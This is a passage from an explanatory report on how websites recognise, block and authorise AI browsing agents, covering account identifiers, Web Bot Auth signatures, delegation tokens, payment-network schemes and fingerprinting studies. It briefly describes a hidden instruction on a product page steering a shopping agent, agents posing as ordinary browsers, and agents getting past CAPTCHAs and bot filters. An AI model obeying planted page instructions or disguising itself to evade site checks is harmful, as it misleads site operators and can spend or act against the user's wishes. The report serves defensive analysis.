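| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from customer accounts | Security, especially of money transfers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them from customer accounts | Security |
| Yelp | Admits those that pay for its data licensing program | Commercial |
| eBay | Its rules ban unauthorized agents that buy for users | Commercial |
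| Delta | Agents can't book tickets | Delta says it has no booking integration for them, and has not confirmed a deliberate block |
| Walmart | Meta's agent Muse ran into checks | Walmart says it did not design the checks to stop Muse |

The model helps explain why banks are stricter. A wrong transfer can cost far more than a wrong grocery order, so h is much larger for a bank, and a tiny share of bad visits can justify a complete block. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents use shared credentials and read information off the screen to move money, and called these methods unsafe. He also warned that customers who give an agent their credentials may be liable for what it does.

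Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by saying that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. That is true of honest customers, but a site that sees only the agent can't tell which customers are honest. Identifying the customer would not solve the whole problem either, because, as *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) points out, agents do things for customers that the customers would not do themselves.

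### Acting on one account

Cloudflare's solution is an identifier for each account, which it calls a Hashed User ID. It already offered this identifier for fighting account fraud. On 4 November 2026, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced tools that show site owners which personal agents visit them. A site that uses the fraud product can also see which accounts those agents are using. Suppose Ana's agent signs in to her account at an online marketplace that has turned the feature on:

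1. The agent enters Ana's username and password in the login form. The request passes through Cloudflare on its way to the marketplace.
2. Cloudflare recognizes the login and computes an identifier from the username.
3. The identifier appears in the marketplace's security records. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), the record of the login also names the agent.
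4. If someone is misusing the account, the marketplace can write a firewall rule against its identifier. The agent's other users can carry on.

A hash is a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In outline, an identifier of this kind could be

ID = H(k, username)

where H is the hash and k is a secret value for that website. Ana's username always gives the same ID at the marketplace, so its records of her account stay together. At another website k is different, so the two sites can't find shared customers by comparing IDs. The secret also prevents an easy attack. Without it, anyone who obtained the IDs could hash a long list of email addresses and look for matches. This formula is an illustration rather than Cloudflare's published method, but Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, describes the same properties. The IDs are stable and specific to one domain,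 and Cloudflare does not store the username as part of the service.

The identifier does little to hide Ana from the marketplace, which knows her username because she has an account there. The marketplace can also have Cloudflare pass the ID to its servers and store it beside her name. It then has a history of the account that includes login locations, networks, devices, browsers and now the agents that have acted for it. Ana may be happy for the marketplace to use this history to spot a thief, but less happy for it to record which AI products she uses.

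Cloudflare, rather than an agent provider such as OpenAI or Meta, computes the ID from the login. A dishonest provider therefore can't give an abusive customer a new ID after each block, or attach an honest customer's ID to someone else's visit. But a provider whose agent has Ana's password, or a thief who has it, could still act in her account without her permission, and the ID would point to Ana. A rule that stops the thief would also lock Ana out until the marketplace restored her account.

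An abuser can also open new accounts. Lee argues that this takes far more effort than changing network addresses, particularly if a site checks new registrations for throwaway email addresses. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* offers the feature only in early access, to enterprise customers of its bot management product, who have to turn it on.

The ID also depends on a login, so it can't single out a person whose agent only reads public pages. For such cases, Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials, which would let a site limit or block one user of a platform without learning who that user is.

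Cloudflare set out its general argument in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a day after introducing the tools. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) explains that Cloudflare wants websites to be able to recognize users and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly. Sites have been able to block services that hide their users, such as VPNs, and ask people to switch them off, but Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo notes that Cloudflare doesn't say how much traffic comes from agents now or when they will become the majority. Cloudflare also sells the tools it recommends, but the problem exists regardless of its forecast because blocking a whole platform already turns away honest customers.

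### Two signatures and no permission

A Hashed User ID shows which account an agent has entered, but not whether the account's owner sent the agent. Web Bot Auth cannot show this either, because the draft by Meunier and Major does not define delegation.

One might hope to fill the gap by adding signatures, so that everyone involved in a request signs it. The draft allows this, and its example involves an agent that acts for a user called Alice and works through a remote browser. Both the agent and the browser sign. With invented addresses and some details left out, such a request could look like this:

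```
GET /flights HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: agent="https://helper.example",
    browser="https://cloudbrowser.example"
Signature-Input: agent=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="agent");...,
    browser=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="agent"
        "signature-agent";key="browser"
        "signature";key="agent" "signature-input";key="agent");...
Signature: agent=:...:, browser=:...:
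```

The agent's signature shows the airline that someone with Helper's private key signed a request for /flights at this airline. The browser's signature covers the same host and path as well as the agent's signature, so the browser must have signed after the agent's signature was added.

The two signatures give the airline good evidence that Helper's request went through CloudBrowser, but no evidence about Alice, who signed nothing. The request would look the same if Helper had acted on its own or had misunderstood her. According to the draft, a signature covering another one "does not express authorization, delegation, or consent".

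The browser has to sign the host and path again so that an attacker can't reuse its signature on a request for a different path. If it signed only the host, the agent's signature and the list of parts the agent had signed, an attacker could copy all the headers onto a request for /cancel-booking. The agent's signature would fail because the path had changed, but the browser's would still be valid. An airline that checked only the browser's signature might believe that Helper had asked to cancel a booking. To prevent this, the draft requires the browser to sign everything the agent's signature covers, and requires websites to check every signature separately. If the browser has changed one of those parts, such as the path, it must not include the agent's signature in what it signs.

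The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet doesn't give websites a way to check whether a user asked for a particular visit.

### Naming the user in a header

The simplest way for an agent to claim delegated status is to state whom it represents. A 2026 proposal called Agent-First Web would have agents do this in a header. With an invented header name, a request from the shopping agent ShopHelper might include these lines:

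```
User-Agent: ShopHelper/1.0
Acting-For: ana@mail.example
```

On its own, the second line is as easy to forge as the first, so a site that relied on it would let strangers into Ana's account. Sending the line could be worse than sending no header, because it also gives Ana's address to every site the agent visits.

The security would have to come from the signature and token that the proposal suggests adding. If ShopHelper signs the header, nobody can change Ana's name to another customer's without invalidating the signature, and the marketplace knows which company to blame if the claim is false. But ShopHelper is still the only one vouching for Ana's permission. A token can add a second party if its issuer has checked with Ana.

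### Delegation tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) designed a delegation token for this purpose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do.

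The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, made a related argument in its 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. An agent that signs in with Ana's password is impersonating her, even if she told it to, because the site's records show only Ana. With true delegation, the records show both Ana and the agent acting for her. The contents of a token for ShopHelper could look like this, using field names from existing standards:

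```
{
  "iss": "https://login.market.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "https://shophelper.example" },
  "aud": "https://market.example",
  "scope": "orders:read basket:write",
  "exp": 1796130000
}
```

To create it, the marketplace's login service ("iss", the issuer) asks Ana to sign in herself and shows her the permissions ShopHelper has requested. If she agrees, the service signs a token that names her as the subject and ShopHelper as the actor. The token lets ShopHelper read her orders and fill her basket, but not pay. It works at only one marketplace ("aud", the audience) and expires at 1 p.m. UTC on 1 December 2026.

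The marketplace can check all of this before it carries out a request. If ShopHelper also signs its requests, the marketplace can compare the signer's address with the actor in the token, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without ShopHelper's key. Ana can cancel the token without changing her password. If ShopHelper passes part of the job to another agent, it can give that agent a narrower permission, such as reading orders only.

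The token proves that someone signed in as Ana gave ShopHelper these permissions, but not that she wanted everything ShopHelper does with them. If a hidden instruction on a product page makes the agent add ten televisions to her basket, the request is still within the token's scope. A narrower scope limits the damage, but asking Ana to approve every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

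Adoption is also a problem, because a site has to offer such tokens, whereas an agent with a browser and a password can use almost any site today. Amazon and the banks that block agents would first have to decide to let them in. IETF participants have proposed further mechanisms for verifiable delegation, which Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes as part of an emerging "authority layer for the Internet".

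### Approval by a payment network

Shops that accept cards already rely on a card network that knows both sides of a sale. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate agents. Unlike in ordinary Web Bot Auth, the card network approves the agent. Under Visa's protocol, a shop can look up the signer's key in Visa's directory instead of deciding for itself whether to trust an unfamiliar address.

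According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*, merchants wanted to distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots, and to know whether an agent represents an existing customer and what instructions the customer gave it. The agent's signature answers only the first question. Visa's protocol also lets the agent send information about the customer with its signature. The shop may recognize the customer from this information, but it depends on the agent to report the customer's instructions correctly.

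The table compares these methods. The row for tokens assumes that the website's own login service issues them.

| Method | Who vouches | What the website can check | False claim that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header naming the user | Only the sender | Whether it has a customer of that name | That the sender acts for any customer it names |
| The same header, signed by the provider | The provider | That the provider sent this name | That a customer gave the provider permission |
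| Delegation token | The site's login service, after the user agrees | The user, the agent, the permitted actions and the expiry time | That the user wanted a particular action within the permission |
| Payment network's scheme | Visa or Mastercard, for agents it has approved | That an approved agent signed the request | That the customer gave the instruction the agent reports |

A payment scheme also covers only part of what agents do. It is of little use to a news publisher checking whether a reader asked for an article, or to a bank whose customer wants an agent to look at a statement.

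None of these methods can prove what a customer wanted, so another approach is to limit what a mistaken or dishonest agent can spend. Cloudflare announced virtual wallets for agents in August 2026. IDTechWire's *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments* (2026) reports that each wallet can have an allowance, a list of permitted merchants and a maximum amount per transaction. If Ana gave her agent a wallet with $100 and a limit of $40 per purchase, it could not buy the ten televisions. At the time of the announcement, people could only reserve names for their wallets, and payments were due to follow.

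Cloudflare has also announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which will bring standards bodies proposals for proving whom an agent works for. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members. Their identity matters because such a scheme needs websites that will accept the proof and providers that will supply it, and a provider whose agent already logs in with the customer's password has little reason to help.

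## Recognising agents without relying on what they declare

Pogorelec, citing Cequence's findings, reports that a large consumer company launched a personal AI agent in September 2026, and that new automated traffic reached a major telecom carrier's websites the next day. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed extra login checks, reviewed bills and put new devices in shopping carts. It identified itself as a normal browser on a desktop computer.

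The agent stood out because it changed browser versions so quickly. After one release, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version. The share of the agent's traffic on that version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated a fleet of cloud browsers.

This clue works for a stream of traffic but not for a single visit. Suppose customers send a million requests a day and update at a steady rate over the two weeks, while the agent sends 25,000 requests a day. After two days, about 143,000 customer requests and 24,500 agent requests a day come from the new version, so customers still send 85% of that version's requests. Cequence must have had another way to separate the agent's traffic before measuring how fast it changed, but Pogorelec doesn't describe it.

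Pogorelec doesn't name the agent either, but it may have been Meta's Muse. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic* that Cequence found Muse at more than half of the customers it studied, and that Muse can also pose as an ordinary browser.

### Typing, scrolling and browser settings

*FP-Agent* tested whether a website could recognise agents one visit at a time. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a test site where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. They sent seven agents to it: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 students made 546 visits, doing the same tasks on their own computers.

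A script on the site recorded browser signals about each visitor's software and machine, such as the screen size, fonts and time zone. It also recorded behavioral signals about how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the pointer. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and had it sort the rest into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people.

They scored it with F1, which combines two measures. For Comet, precision (P) is the share of visits labeled "Comet" that really came from Comet, and recall (R) is the share of Comet's visits that received that label:

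F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the average over the eight classes.

| Signals | Trained on all three tasks | Tested on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behavior | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser signals alone did worst because some agents share them. Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac, but each operates a page in its own way. People typed more slowly than any agent and with much more varied timing.

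The method's main weakness, shown in the last column, is that a classifier trained on two tasks often mislabeled visits on the third, because filling in a flight form involves different actions from reading a forum. Real websites have far more than three kinds of task. Adding browser signals helped because they don't depend on what the visitor is doing.

The classifier's score leveled off after about one minute of activity when it used both kinds of signal, but took about three minutes with behavior alone. By then, most agents had finished their task.

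The classifier has only eight classes, so it would label a new agent as one of the seven known agents or as a person. Known agents also change. ChatGPT agent's browser fingerprint varied during the study, probably because OpenAI updated the agent.

The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks, and the researchers suggest that Cloudflare recognized it because the agent identifies itself. The comparison favors their classifier, because they had trained it on these seven agents and Cloudflare sells more advanced detection to paying customers.

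### Recognition without behavior

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) used only technical signals, not behavior, to identify agents. They tested six: ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Skyvern, BrowserUse, OpenClaw and Crawl4AI. Their data covers 1,383 visits, including some by older automation tools and by the researchers themselves. The table shows how often a classifier assigned a visit to the right tool or to a person.

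| Signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network address and its owner | 59.6% |
| How the client sets up an encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
| All signals | 99.3% |

Agents in the cloud were easiest to recognize because they run on uniform machines. The classifier could identify ChatGPT agent from its encrypted connections alone. An agent on a user's own computer has the user's network address and often the user's browser, so network signals couldn't distinguish it from the user. The "stealth" modes that some agents offer, meant to hide automation, often made them easier to detect because they introduced inconsistencies.

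The same study shows why websites might want such methods. A filter that blocked known bot names in the User-Agent string stopped none of the six agents. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defense tested, including two CAPTCHA systems, with at least one of the language models tried. This partly supports Siefker's claim that modern AI easily solves CAPTCHAs, though one of the two systems stopped Crawl4AI and BrowserUse.

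The 99.3% figure comes from a narrow test in which all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers. The agents that run locally used the same computers, so the result shows that a site can distinguish an agent from a person on one machine, but not how the classifier would treat the phones, tablets and old laptops that real customers use.

### Whether a language model takes part

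A website can't tell from a signed identity, such as ChatGPT agent's, whether an AI is involved in the visit. The signature shows that the sender had access to the company's signing key, but a plain script could send requests signed with the same key. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) look for evidence that a language model takes part in the visit.

Xu and Li have in mind services built for agents, which ordinary programs can also use. A script can submit junk thousands of times with almost no computing power, while an agent uses computing power on each step. They compare this with a CAPTCHA, which requires some human attention on each visit.

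Their first method is a reading test:

1. The server picks names and values at random and stores them privately.
2. It inserts them into a prewritten report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and adds a question. In one example, a laboratory report gives values of 0.14 for the receptor GABA-A and 8.35 for CXCR4, among many other numbers, and the question asks which receptor had the higher value.
3. The client reads the report and answers "CXCR4".
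4. The server works out the answer from its stored values and compares the two.

Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. A script that looked for matching words near the answer scored 21%, and one that used fixed grammatical patterns scored 4%. The test used an average of 1,647 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

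A 21% pass rate is high for a barrier. If attempts are independent, a script with that rate would pass at least once in five tries 69% of the time (1 − 0.79⁵). Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the script's success rate to 0.9% (0.21³), but a model with average accuracy would then fail 10% of the time and use nearly 5,000 tokens. A better script would raise these pass rates, and Xu and Li tested only two simple ones.

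Their second method analyzes ordinary visits. Twelve people, several scripted bots and three kinds of agent made 720 visits to a test shop. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on the third, using different people for training and testing. Average accuracy was 95.8%. The classifiers identified every person correctly, and their only errors were between bots and agents, which the method is meant to distinguish. Two classifiers labeled about 13% of the bot visits as agents, while another made no errors.

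Neither method shows that a model directs the whole visit. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model for the reading test and a script for everything after it. More frequent tests would make this more expensive, but they would also raise costs for honest agents.

Xu and Li also propose a score from 0 to 100 for a site's confidence that a visitor is an agent. A visitor gets 100 if it passes the reading test or presents a verified identity. Accepting a verified identity undermines the purpose of the score, because a script using an agent's valid identity would also get 100.

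### False alarms on people

None of the three studies found much confusion between people and agents. *FP-Agent* made no errors when it used both kinds of signal. When Fayolle and colleagues used browser signals, their classifier confused only two modes of the same agent with each other.

But these results rest on few human visits. *FP-Agent* tested its classifier on about 109. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 109 independent visits is (1 − p)¹⁰⁹. This is 5% when p is 2.7%, so the result is compatible with a rate almost that high. Xu and Li's test had only 24 human visits, by four people, and the same calculation gives a rate of nearly 12%.

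Even a low false-alarm rate matters because most visitors to an ordinary shop are people. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits, of which 1,000 are by agents. At a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, the classifier would flag about 2,700 human visits. Even if it also caught every agent, 73% of the flagged visits would be human. At a rate of 0.1%, 9% would be. The studies are too small to distinguish between these two rates.

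The errors would probably mostly affect people with unusual software or habits. Someone who uses a screen reader, dictates text or navigates by keyboard may produce few of the pointer movements that a classifier uses to recognise people. None of the studies reports results for such users, and all the participants in *FP-Agent* were undergraduates at one university.

A shop that correctly recognises agents can still lose customers if it treats every agent as an attack. Worley (2026) writes in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* that legitimate shoppers who use agents increasingly trigger anti-bot systems. Worley works for SEON, which sells fraud prevention.

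### Monitoring every visitor

An agent's signature discloses something about the agent, whereas behavioral recognition requires a site to collect data on all its visitors, including people who have never used an agent.

In July 2026, Cloudflare began offering Precursor, which adds a script to a site's pages and follows each visitor's behavior for the whole session. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that the script records signals such as pointer movement and keyboard activity and regularly sends them to Cloudflare. They argue that automation can look human for a moment but not for a whole session. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore count 206 million Precursor evaluations in one day, across more than 73,000 sites and other domains.

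CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* calls the system a significant expansion of monitoring in visitors' browsers. Cloudflare says it records the rhythm of typing but not which keys people press, and that it doesn't link the data to accounts or lasting profiles. These limits would prevent the worst misuse, but outsiders would find them hard to check because Cloudflare deliberately makes the script hard to read and processes the data on its own servers.

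Browser signals pose a privacy risk because they can distinguish people as well as agents. The students in *FP-Agent* produced 57 different browser fingerprints. Some students shared a fingerprint, but a site that kept such data could recognize many returning visitors without a login or cookie.

### Checking a declared name

Fingerprinting needs no cooperation from the agent's provider, which matters because few agents offer a verified identity. It can also expose a false name. Fayolle and colleagues found that Crawl4AI declared an old browser version that didn't match what its browser reported elsewhere. At the marketplace where attackers tried stolen passwords under an agent's name, comparing the traffic's fingerprint with the real agent's might have revealed the forgery before thousands of logins failed.

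Fingerprinting still gives only a probability. A match shows that a visitor resembles ChatGPT agent, but other software may resemble it too, by chance or by design, and *FP-Agent* predicts that future agents will behave more like people. A valid signature is stronger evidence because producing one requires OpenAI's key. A site therefore has good reason to accept a valid signature as proof of the provider and to use fingerprints for the many visitors that don't sign.

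Recognising the software doesn't show who is responsible for a visit. Lee and Elmore report that control of a session often passes from a person to an agent and back, so one label for the session can be wrong for part of it. Even a perfect classifier that detected Claude for Chrome could not determine whether the account's owner or a thief had started the agent.

The telecom carrier had better evidence that customers had sent the agent, because the agent had passed the carrier's extra login checks. This didn't prove that the customers wanted everything it did. More than 270,000 of the agent's transactions scored as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.
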